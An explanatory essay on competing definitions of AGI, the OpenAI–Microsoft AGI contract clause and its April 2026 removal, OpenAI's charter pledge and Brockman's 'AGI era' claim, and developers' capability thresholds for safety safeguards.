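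The decline is uncertain because each of the two periods had only seven models with complete scores. The five benchmarks also leave out vision and long-term memory, where GPT-5 did badly, so a strong factor among them doesn't show that a model is good all round. The factor describes how scores vary together, not how high they are, so a group of models could have a very strong general factor even if all of them were worse than a ten-year-old at everything.

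Krakauer's result therefore can't show where an AGI threshold lies, but it does affect how one might design a test. When one factor explains nearly all the variation in models' scores, a model's coding score is a good predictor of its mathematics score, and a short test can replace a long one. If models are becoming more specialised, these shortcuts become less reliable.

### Which definitions could settle an argument?

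Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a useful definition of AGI must set an achievable goal, avoid contradicting itself, and allow progress to be measured. They conclude that every definition they examined fails at least one of these conditions. In their view, Hendrycks and colleagues' definition contradicts itself because human abilities are not general. They consider Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI unachievable because no system with finite resources could perform well at such a wide range of tasks. They also argue that OpenAI's definition provides no way to measure progress, since testers would have to keep adding benchmarks for an ever-growing set of tasks.

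The complaint about the Levels seems too harsh, since a Competent rating requires only human-level performance on most non-physical tasks. But the point about OpenAI's definition matters for any rule that depends on that definition. Goldfeder and colleagues would instead measure how quickly a system learns useful new tasks. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful, so a tester using their definition would face much the same problem.

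*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* is more directly concerned with settling claims. It rates families of definitions on five criteria:

- whether competent testers could apply the definition and agree on the result
- whether it requires breadth, with the range of tasks fixed in advance
- whether it is clear about how far the system must act on its own
- whether it specifies whom or what to compare the system with
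- whether the same rule keeps the same meaning over time

The paper then applies each family to the common claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025.

| Family | Testable | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | AGI, if one accepts the tasks |
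| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace workers |
| Graded levels (Levels of AGI) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | Only "Emerging" |
| Psychometric (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Not AGI |
| Learning new tasks (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Not AGI |

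A sixth position, that no single definition is possible or desirable, gives no verdict.

The family of definitions that is easiest to meet has the worst ratings, largely because the person claiming AGI can pick the tasks. No family gets a high rating for stability. One researcher chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has yet checked whether other people would give the same ratings. Some of the evidence has also quickly become outdated. The "not AGI" verdict for learning new tasks relied on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find easy, on which the best entry in a 2025 competition scored 24%. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test.

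### Is Claude Fable 5.2 AGI?

Early in 2026, *Do we already have AGI?* by the writer Benjamin Todd compared the models of the time with four definitions and answered "not yet" for each. The models could do coding tasks lasting several hours at an expert level, but were worse than almost everyone at organising anything that took more than a couple of days. One can repeat the comparison with Claude Fable 5.2, released by Anthropic on 9 November 2026 and among the strongest public models.

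**The economic definition.** The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. If "most" economically valuable work means more than half, Fable 5.2 falls about nine points short of AGI, though it would qualify if the threshold were 40%.

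Even a score of 51% might not be enough. The index covers only work that people can do remotely, and it counts a tie as a success, whereas OpenAI's charter requires AI to outperform people. The distribution of successes also matters. A system could score 50% by always matching professionals at half of all kinds of project, or by matching them half the time at every kind.

OpenAI's definition also requires the system to be highly autonomous. METR's time horizons give some idea of how autonomous models are. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, largely in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder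 tasks.

Whether three days is "highly autonomous" depends on the reader. METR's definition of AGI includes projects lasting months, so 27 hours falls far short of it. According to METR, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, they would reach one working month (about 167 hours) in roughly nine and a half months, and three working months in about fifteen. Requiring a model to succeed only half the time is also lenient. Employers expect an accountant to be right far more often than that, and a stricter success rate would give a shorter horizon.

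Fable 5.2 has no published score under the psychometric definition, so we can't say whether it qualifies as AGI. If the threshold were 50%, GPT-5 would already have passed with 57%, and a much stronger model presumably would too. To reach 100%, Fable 5.2 would need full marks on everything from long-term memory to rhythm. Todd expected GPT-5.4, with good software around it, to beat GPT-5's score, especially on memory, but highly doubted that it would reach 100%.

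**The percentile definition.** Levels of AGI defines a Competent AGI as one that matches the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation, so Fable 5.2 may well be Competent or better in those fields. The Remote Labor Index suggests that Fable 5.2 isn't yet Competent at most kinds of work, but the index compares AI with professionals whom clients chose to pay, and they may be better than the median skilled adult. Fable 5.2 clearly meets the lowest level, Emerging AGI.

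**The new-task definition.** François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills for tasks it wasn't prepared for. ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in a series based on this idea, puts a system in unfamiliar environments where it must take many steps to succeed. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that by November, Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup. That score would pass a 75% threshold, though it falls short of solving every environment.

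| Definition | Evidence on Fable 5.2 | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index | Not AGI if "most" means over half | A pass mark of 40% |
| Months-long projects (METR) | Up to 27 hours for the best public models | Not AGI | A requirement of three days |
| Psychometric | No published score | Unknown | A pass mark of 50% would probably make it AGI |
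| Percentile | Strong in software, weaker in freelance work | Emerging AGI; Competent AGI unproven | Counting only coding tasks |
| Learning new tasks | 79% on ARC-AGI-3 | Not AGI if it must solve everything | A pass mark of 75% |

In November 2026, someone could therefore have found a respectable definition of AGI and a plausible pass mark to support a claim that it had been reached, or just as easily a claim that it had not.

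### Turning a test into a trigger

A company and its business partner could still agree on a test, a pass mark and a tester, which would make the threshold measurable, if somewhat arbitrary. They would face three difficulties.

The first is that abilities are uneven. A trigger based on an average can go off while a model still has a crippling weakness, and one that requires every ability may go off very late. Under a strict reading of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, a system that did better research than any scientist wouldn't be AGI if it couldn't tell whether two rhythms matched. That weakness might be an acceptable reason to delay a payment, but it would be a strange reason to postpone safeguards. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the related point that a rule meant to start protective measures early can reasonably accept false alarms that would be unacceptable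 in a rule for settling public claims.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Krakauer notes that a benchmark no longer distinguishes the leading models once they all score above 90%. This can happen within months. In March 2026, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so a pass mark of 50% would have looked remote, but Fable 5.2 passed it eight months later. The parties could switch to a harder test, but scores on the old one wouldn't carry over, so they would in effect be choosing a new threshold.

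Finally, results depend on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. If the pass mark were 90%, the model would have qualified as AGI only on the adapted setup. A contract could specify the tools, the computing time and the number of attempts, but a setup that is fair today may be out of date within a year, and better software can raise the score of a model that hasn't changed. Some people argue that current models are already intelligent enough to be AGI and lack only the right software around them. Todd replies that if nobody has built that software yet, AGI doesn't exist yet. On that view, a model could cross the threshold months after its release, when its developer was no longer testing it.

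## What did the AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft do?

The AGI clause limited what Microsoft got in return for investing in OpenAI. Microsoft could use and sell OpenAI's technology, but at first only technology that fell short of AGI.

### The 2019 licence

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which needed the money for computing power. OpenAI (2019) said that building a product to cover its costs would have changed its focus. It planned instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the licences would help pay for building AGI, and that OpenAI would refuse to license even pre-AGI technology if that went against its mission.

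The 2019 announcement described an AGI as a system that masters more fields than any one human "to the world-expert level", like a combination of Curie, Turing and Bach. The contract used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Outsiders could confirm this only in 2026, when the contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, as *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reported. The two thresholds differ because a system that was brilliant at physics, computing and music might fit the announcement but be useless in most jobs.

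OpenAI published no test to go with the definition. According to VentureBeat, by November 2023 OpenAI stated on its website that the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company would decide when it had reached AGI. Once they decided that a system was AGI, Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover it. Changing the rule presumably required both companies to agree, as with any contract.

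OpenAI would therefore benefit from declaring AGI early, because it could then keep its best models to itself or sell them on new terms. Microsoft had rights to everything OpenAI built before the declaration, so it would benefit from a delay.

Microsoft had influence at OpenAI, although it had no seat on the board that would decide whether AGI had been reached. Court filings examined by GeekWire show that Microsoft could block major changes to OpenAI's structure, because it had contributed 85% of the money from the limited partners who voted on them. After the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, he discussed possible new directors with Microsoft by text message while negotiating his return. Satya Nadella and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, rejected at least one candidate. Microsoft, which had the most to lose from a declaration of AGI, therefore helped choose the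 people who could make one, although the messages that GeekWire quotes don't mention the AGI clause.

### The $100 billion definition

The companies signed a new agreement in 2023, the year Microsoft invested another $10 billion, and did not publish it. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, described the agreement's definition of AGI from documents OpenAI had given investors. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes the key passage. Under this definition, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could earn all the profit that Microsoft and the other early investors were allowed to receive, about $100 billion.

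According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the profit condition was added to the older one, so a system would also have to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. The new condition made an early declaration of AGI much harder to justify, which suited Microsoft. OpenAI expected revenue of $4 billion in 2024, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*. At that rate, reaching $100 billion would have taken 25 years even if all the revenue had been profit, but OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

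The figure is less precise than it looks, because the definition required only the *ability* to generate the profits. Someone would have had to forecast how much a system could earn, and the reported wording gives no period over which to count. People could therefore have disagreed about whether a system able to do most office work met the condition on the day it was finished, before it had earned anything, or only once the profits appeared in the accounts.

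Profit is also a strange measure of intelligence. If three companies sold equally capable AI, competition might push prices so low that none of them could make $100 billion, even if their systems outperformed people at nearly everything. The condition made commercial sense, though, because it let Microsoft keep its rights until OpenAI's technology could generate enough profit to pay early investors everything they could claim.

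The Information's reporting also raised doubts about how much Microsoft would lose. The Decoder mentions a source who said Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. If that was right, Microsoft would have lost less from an AGI declaration in, say, 2027 than OpenAI's website implied.

### The expert panel

By the end of 2024 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that has a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. It needed Microsoft's approval, and a round of funding led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of 2025. The talks took nearly a year, and Fortune (2025) judged that Microsoft had won significant concessions.

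The agreement of 28 October 2025 changed who made the decision. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The agreement also changed what would follow. OpenAI (2025) listed several terms with different end points:

| Term | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Azure's exclusive right to host the interface through which other software uses OpenAI's models | At AGI |
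| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft of a share of its revenue | When the panel verified AGI, though OpenAI would spread the payments over a longer period |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | At the end of 2032, including for models built after AGI |
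| A limit on the computing power behind any AGI that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology | When OpenAI declared AGI |

Under the old terms, a declaration of AGI would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's future models. Under the revised terms, Microsoft would keep access to those models until 2032 and would lose mainly its exclusivity and its share of the revenue. It would also gain a little, because a declaration would lift the limit on its own use of computing power.

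The revenue share still gave OpenAI a strong reason to declare AGI early. The Information reported in 2024 that the share was 20%. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was more than $20 billion, so a year of payments would have been about $4 billion if the share was still 20% and applied to all revenue.

The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration of AGI, but not against a late one. Under the published terms, only OpenAI could start the process, so if it had built AGI and not declared it, nobody else could have asked the panel to review the matter. This gap was small in a commercial contract, because OpenAI would save money by declaring AGI.

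The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies hadn't said who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what they meant by AGI. In a livestream quoted in *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, Altman called AGI a "process over a number of years that we're in the middle of" and said it was more useful to aim for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If AGI is a process that takes years, it's hard to see how a panel could have decided when it had been reached.

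On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, it issued a joint statement with Microsoft saying that the terms between the two companies hadn't changed, including the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved (OpenAI, 2026). The statement didn't repeat the definition, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the profit condition still applied. It also didn't name any members of the panel or explain their method. Neither company appears to have published these details since, and it isn't clear that they ever appointed anyone to the panel. OpenAI never formally declared AGI while the clause was in force, so the panel never had to rule.

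### Dates instead of AGI

Two months later the companies removed AGI from the deal. Under the amendment of 27 April 2026, OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030. These payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft stops paying a share of its own revenue to OpenAI.

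OpenAI's (2026) announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and so did Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. In September, Brockman said that no contractual provision depended on the term "AGI" any longer, which supports their reading.

Both companies might have wanted this because of how the vague definition affected their bargaining. Nobody could be sure how a panel or a court would interpret "most economically valuable work". Suppose OpenAI is considering declaring AGI at the start of 2027, the revenue share is worth $4 billion a year, and both companies think the declaration has a one in four chance of being upheld. If it is upheld, OpenAI saves $16 billion by the end of 2030. The attempt is therefore worth $4 billion to OpenAI on average, and OpenAI can ask for something in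 return for giving it up.

Microsoft has leverage too. The declaration has a three-in-four chance of failing, in which case OpenAI has to keep paying, with no end date in the published terms. OpenAI would also have spent months in a public dispute with one of its largest shareholders. A clear definition would have removed one side's leverage. OpenAI would have had nothing to threaten Microsoft with if both companies had known that AGI was ten years off, and Microsoft would have had little reason to hold out if both had known that it was a month away.

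The October terms also made it hard for the companies to plan, because the payments could have stopped within a year or continued for decades. The new terms set an end date, which no panel has to verify. Microsoft now has several years of income that no declaration can interrupt, and the end date and cap together let OpenAI know the most it will ever owe.

This is only a partial explanation. The companies said they wanted predictability and flexibility, not that the definition had caused trouble, and they had other reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI had already arranged to use Google's cloud and to distribute one of its products through Amazon's, and Microsoft was working with Anthropic. Wes Miller, an analyst quoted by Foley, thought the amendment would help distract regulators who worried that Microsoft was locking customers in. Dropping the AGI clause was part of a larger trade, and the public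 record doesn't show how much either side conceded for it.

OpenAI and Microsoft negotiated instead of asking a court to decide what AGI meant. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* had called a contractual dispute almost inevitable because the agreement was so opaque and the sums so large.

### What carries over to safety rules

The clause divided commercial rights between the two companies. No published version required OpenAI to test an AGI for dangerous abilities or to guard it more closely than earlier models. The closest thing to a safety requirement was in the October 2025 announcement, which extended Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails" but didn't define those guardrails.

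The original clause arguably protected the public indirectly, by keeping AGI under the control of a nonprofit with a duty to humanity. This argument depends on trusting the nonprofit's board more than Microsoft's. Any such protection largely disappeared in October 2025, when Microsoft gained rights to post-AGI models, six months before the clause ended.

OpenAI first defined AGI by what AI can do, but by 2023 its contract with Microsoft had added a condition about what investors could earn. If a safety rule had required strong safeguards "at AGI" and used the contract's definition, a system that could help design a new virus would not have triggered the rule until it could also generate $100 billion in profits. This is a single case, and the profit condition is known only from press reports, but it's a good reason not to base a safety rule on a definition negotiated for another purpose.

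The panel gives some support to the case for having outsiders check developers' thresholds. OpenAI agreed that independent experts could overrule it on whether it had built AGI, its founding goal, so it can't easily argue that such judgements must always stay inside the company. But it agreed when it urgently needed Microsoft's approval for its restructuring. The people whom a dangerous model might harm can't block OpenAI's plans, so they don't have the same power to bargain for a panel.

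A safety panel would also need different powers. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI too early, so the experts only needed to check a declaration once OpenAI made it. But a developer has an incentive to avoid a finding that its model has a dangerous ability, so a panel that could review only positive findings might never see the case. The panel would need the right to open a review itself, and access to the test results before the developer announces anything.

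A safety rule also could not simply copy the April 2026 solution, in which the companies replaced AGI with a date. That worked for them because a payment is worth much the same whatever the models can do by then. But safeguards against a dangerous ability have to be ready when the ability arrives, so someone still has to decide whether a model has it.

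## What followed when OpenAI's president said AGI had arrived?

When Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether it had. But OpenAI's website still included its 2018 charter, which promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions.

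Companies rarely promise to help a competitor, but the pledge follows from OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. According to the charter, OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this.

### What would trigger the pledge?

The definition requires a project to be close to AGI, ahead of OpenAI, and both value-aligned and safety-conscious. OpenAI didn't explain which values it meant or how much caution it would expect. A rival that had strict safety rules but sold its models to armies might pass or fail, depending on who was judging.

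The nearest thing to a test is a forecast, since OpenAI suggested that a typical condition might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A forecast makes sense because help that began only after the rival had built AGI would come too late to prevent a race. But OpenAI would have to forecast the progress of a competitor whose unreleased models it can't examine. Relying on the competitor's own forecast has problems too. In March 2025, Anthropic predicted that AI matching Nobel Prize winners would emerge within about two years. If Anthropic expected to build such AI itself, it already met the condition by its own forecast.

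The charter doesn't name anyone to make the decision, so OpenAI would make it, judging the rival's values, how close the rival was to AGI and whether it was ahead. A rival could ask for help but couldn't require OpenAI to give it.

It is also unclear what OpenAI would have to do. To "stop competing" could mean cancelling a training run, withdrawing ChatGPT from sale, or merely no longer trying to overtake the rival. OpenAI planned to work out the details in case-by-case agreements, so it could technically keep the pledge by offering terms that the rival refused. Competition law might also prevent such agreements, since it generally forbids competitors to agree not to compete. Even milder cooperation raises this concern. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety between AI companies (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic,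 and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

The fifth part of a trigger is the power to change it. OpenAI wrote the charter and could rewrite it freely until October 2025, when two state governments became involved.

The pledge would work badly in a close race, which is the situation OpenAI wrote it for. Suppose OpenAI gives Anthropic a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, Google DeepMind 55% and itself 65%. Both rivals meet the suggested condition, but neither is ahead, so OpenAI can keep competing. If Anthropic's chance then rises to 70%, OpenAI should stop competing because its own estimates put Anthropic five points ahead. Even a careful forecaster could easily be wrong by twenty points, so OpenAI could sincerely persuade itself that it was still ahead.

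### Does the charter still stand?

The pledge might have disappeared when OpenAI restructured. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by advocates who had criticised the plan, reports that OpenAI's first proposal, from December 2024, didn't mention the charter, so by default the new for-profit company wouldn't have inherited the pledge. The attorneys general of California and Delaware then made the charter a condition of not objecting to the restructuring. A lawyer in the Delaware office called it "one of the key concessions that we got".

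OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires its for-profit company to publish the charter, which the agreement describes as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar commitment. The California agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute about it. The attorneys general of both states therefore have some standing to ask about the pledge, which no one clearly had in 2018.

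Attorneys general would still find the charter's pledge hard to enforce. Not For Private Gain argued that OpenAI had recommitted itself to the pledge, but that the pledge would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, where it doesn't appear. An attorney general could probably insist that OpenAI keep the charter on its website. To enforce the pledge, however, they would have to show that a rival was close to AGI, ahead of OpenAI and safe enough, and the charter leaves all of those judgments to OpenAI. The California agreement requires 21 days' notice of some changes, such as a new mission or a move out of the state, but not of changes to the charter.

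On 26 April 2026, the day before OpenAI and Microsoft announced the end of the AGI clause, Altman published a new statement of five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He left out the pledge and used the term "AGI" twice, once when restating the mission and once when saying that OpenAI expects periods when it must collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

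The passage about collaboration comes closest to replacing the pledge. It's broader in one respect, since it could apply while OpenAI is in the lead. But Altman was describing what he expected to happen, and he gave no condition that would oblige OpenAI to act. A company can also collaborate with a rival on safety while competing with it for customers.

Altman gave no reason for the omission, but a post on his personal blog that month may explain it. Desmarais, in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, quotes him as writing that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution is to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. Someone who believes this might not want OpenAI to put its staff and computers behind a single leading project, however careful that project was.

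Desmarais took the new principles to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, but the evidence doesn't establish that. Altman didn't write that the principles replaced the charter, and he promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". Not For Private Gain (2026) found the charter, including the pledge to step aside, still on OpenAI's website shortly before Astra's release.

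OpenAI has done little to clear this up. In October 2025 it agreed with California that the charter describes the principles it will use. In its June 2026 policy agenda, it wrote that the five April principles guide its work. Both statements can be true, but a rival couldn't tell from them whether to expect assistance. Not For Private Gain found "little public indication" of how OpenAI now regards the pledge. The group asked the company to confirm the pledge and describe any preparations for carrying it out in OpenAI's first annual report on its mission, due around the end of October 2026. On the evidence up to Astra's release, the pledge formally stood, but OpenAI had not explained how it would work.

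### What Brockman said, and what OpenAI declared

OpenAI's leaders had spoken of AGI as still to come. In an interview from around April 2026, Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said the debate about how far text models could go was over because they were "going to go to AGI". In late August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*, Altman told *TIME* that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it would call AGI by the end of 2026. Astra was already running when he said this, and *TIME* had watched a demonstration of it. Altman expected it to be the first model to invent things "in a way that matters", which he called "very AGI-like". He doesn't seem to have thought OpenAI had reached AGI yet.

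Brockman went further at the press briefing on 3 September, telling reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", as Siegler recounts. He predicted that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (Horne, 2026) quotes him as adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

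Some reports attributed Brockman's claim to OpenAI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that OpenAI said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, and Fried and Information Age ran headlines crediting OpenAI with the phrase about the AGI era. The attribution is understandable, since Brockman is the company's president and was speaking at its own launch. But when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he didn't say yes, and pointed out that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger. Horne more accurately wrote that Brockman stopped short of declaring AGI on OpenAI's behalf.

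OpenAI did not formally declare that it had built AGI, but it received much of the publicity of a declaration without having to defend one. In the remarks reporters quoted, Brockman didn't name a definition of AGI that Astra met. He stressed Astra's skill at using a computer for tasks such as filling out forms and working through spreadsheets, often at "superhuman speed".

### Who agreed?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on social media the following Monday that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. He isn't an AI researcher, and his company sells the chips that OpenAI trains its models on, so his agreement is weak evidence. The researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas already believed that AGI exists, but by his reasoning it arrived years before Astra.

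Both researchers Information Age interviewed disagreed with Brockman, for different reasons. Toby Walsh said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and he was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such things probably exist, but Walsh's standard is much stricter than the charter's, which a system could meet while failing at some things children find easy.

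Rebecca Johnson didn't believe that Astra was AGI, because she saw "no sufficiently stable definition or measurement construct" by which to judge it. If she is right, neither Brockman's claim nor a confident denial has a scientific basis. She also asked why economic value should define general intelligence, when this ranks productivity above care, ethical judgement and social knowledge.

Brockman's best evidence was Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 test, which OpenAI reported as 98.6%. He called the test "saturated". Franzen pointed out that OpenAI had run Astra with its own software around the model, while other models on the leaderboard may have used different setups. In August, Nvidia had reported 100% on the test's public environments using an elaborate system of its own. Walsh accepted that the test measures how well a system reasons about and adapts to new problems, but said it leaves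 out many other parts of intelligence. ARC Prize called Astra "meaningful progress" towards generalisation but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

Some evidence also counts against the claim under OpenAI's own definition of AGI. Claude Fable 5.2, released two months after Astra, still scored below 50% on the Remote Labor Index, so Astra probably did not outperform people at most economically valuable work in September.

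Siegler, a technology writer, thought the argument about the word was a distraction. He called AGI a marketing term and found OpenAI flippant for using it at a product launch, when nothing would change overnight. He thought it was far more important that, according to the briefing, earlier models had played a significant part in supervising Astra's training. If that continues and speeds up, he wrote, it could lead to a real take-off in AI.

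### What changed in OpenAI's duties?

Brockman's statement did not change OpenAI's obligations. A few years earlier, a finding that OpenAI had built AGI would have had large consequences, but most of them no longer applied by the time he spoke.

| What a finding of AGI could affect | Position on 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Control of the technology | OpenAI had once reserved AGI for its nonprofit to govern, but the 2025 restructuring ended this |
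| Microsoft's rights and OpenAI's payments | The companies had dropped the AGI clause in April |
| The pledge to assist a rival | Still in the charter, but it applies only if a rival comes close first |
| Safeguards for the model | They depended on narrower capability thresholds, such as the one for cybersecurity |

The loss of the nonprofit's role may matter most to the public. Not For Private Gain explains that under the old structure, OpenAI could have chosen not to sell AGI at all if that was best for humanity. The nonprofit now has the same powers over Astra as over any other model. It appoints the for-profit company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. Under its agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI must continue its measures to reduce the risks of "AI and of AGI" to teenagers and others, so these duties applied to Astra whether or not it was called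 AGI.

A formal declaration that OpenAI had built AGI would, if anything, have released the company from its pledge, which covers a project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Once OpenAI had built AGI, no rival could be first, so the pledge would no longer apply. Brockman gave only a personal view, which left the pledge in place. He presumably didn't intend this, but it means that OpenAI can't easily treat the race as over when asked about the pledge.

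Nobody appears to have invoked the charter's assistance clause. Yildirim reports that in mid-September, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, revealed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. This looks more like the collaboration in the April principles than the assistance in the charter, because the companies went on competing. Anthropic and Google had both announced updates to their leading models the week OpenAI released Astra, according to Fried.

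### The case for ignoring the milestone

OpenAI can give a reasonable defence of all this. Walsh, Johnson and Brockman disagree about Astra partly because they disagree about what AGI is, and more testing wouldn't settle that. If heavy obligations depended on whether a model counted as AGI, OpenAI would have a strong reason never to use the term, and critics would have a reason to apply it to every new model. Astra's safeguards avoided this problem because OpenAI had tied them to the model's hacking ability, which it could test.

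This is persuasive about safeguards, but it doesn't deal with the pledge. OpenAI's capability thresholds concern how it handles its own models, and none requires it to stop racing a rival. The danger that prompted the pledge also remains. About ten days after the launch, Amodei called on the industry to slow down and warned of potentially catastrophic outcomes if it didn't, and Altman promptly supported him. If OpenAI now considers AGI too vague a condition for such a promise, it could choose a clearer condition, or withdraw the promise and explain why, as Altman's commitment to transparency seems to require.

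## How do developers' own capability thresholds trigger safety measures?

OpenAI had to protect Astra more strictly because the model met a threshold in the company's own frontier safety framework. Several other developers have written similar rules for themselves, and these can be very simple.

In 2024 Magic, a start-up that builds AI for writing software, published an *AGI Readiness Policy*. It set a threshold of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public test made of programming-contest problems. If a Magic model scored higher, the company would have to add a full system of tests for dangerous abilities, with planned safeguards, to the policy before developing its models much further or releasing them to the public. Magic also set undisclosed thresholds on private coding tests.

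Although the policy's title mentions AGI, its trigger was a coding score. This makes sense for a small company, because tests for dangerous abilities are expensive and a model that fails most contest problems is unlikely to be able to automate AI research or break into well-defended computers. The score was also hard to dispute, since anyone with access to the model could have checked it.

The 50% threshold on LiveCodeBench soon became outdated. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported a score of about 66% for R1, a model that anyone could download, so passing 50% no longer suggested that a developer had gone beyond what existing models could do. LiveCodeBench also adds problems from recent contests, so the same score can represent different levels of skill from one year to the next.

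OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have more elaborate frameworks, in which no single public score triggers safety measures. None of the three uses AGI as a trigger either.

### From a feared harm to a published result

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company first identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities a model would need for each.

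A developer can define a capability threshold by starting from the harm it wants to prevent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers, among other dangers, new chemical or biological weapons whose effects could be as bad as those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic thinks the main obstacle to making one is a shortage of expertise, because perhaps a few hundred people in the world have the necessary skill. It therefore sets the threshold at a model that lets a well-funded team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of those specialists. Anthropic suggests using a world with only the AI models of 2023 as the baseline, so that the comparison stays fixed.

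The developer then needs a test. It can't safely ask a model to design a pandemic virus and check whether the design works, so it tests related skills. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers asked Astra to predict the results of unpublished laboratory experiments. In one test, the model ranked how well harmless stand-ins for three bat coronaviruses entered cells carrying receptors from various mammals. OpenAI had decided that a score of 0.75 would suggest a Critical ability in biology, and Astra scored 0.42. OpenAI also tested a version trained to help with every request, so that it wouldn't mistake a refusal for an inability, and that version scored 0.45.

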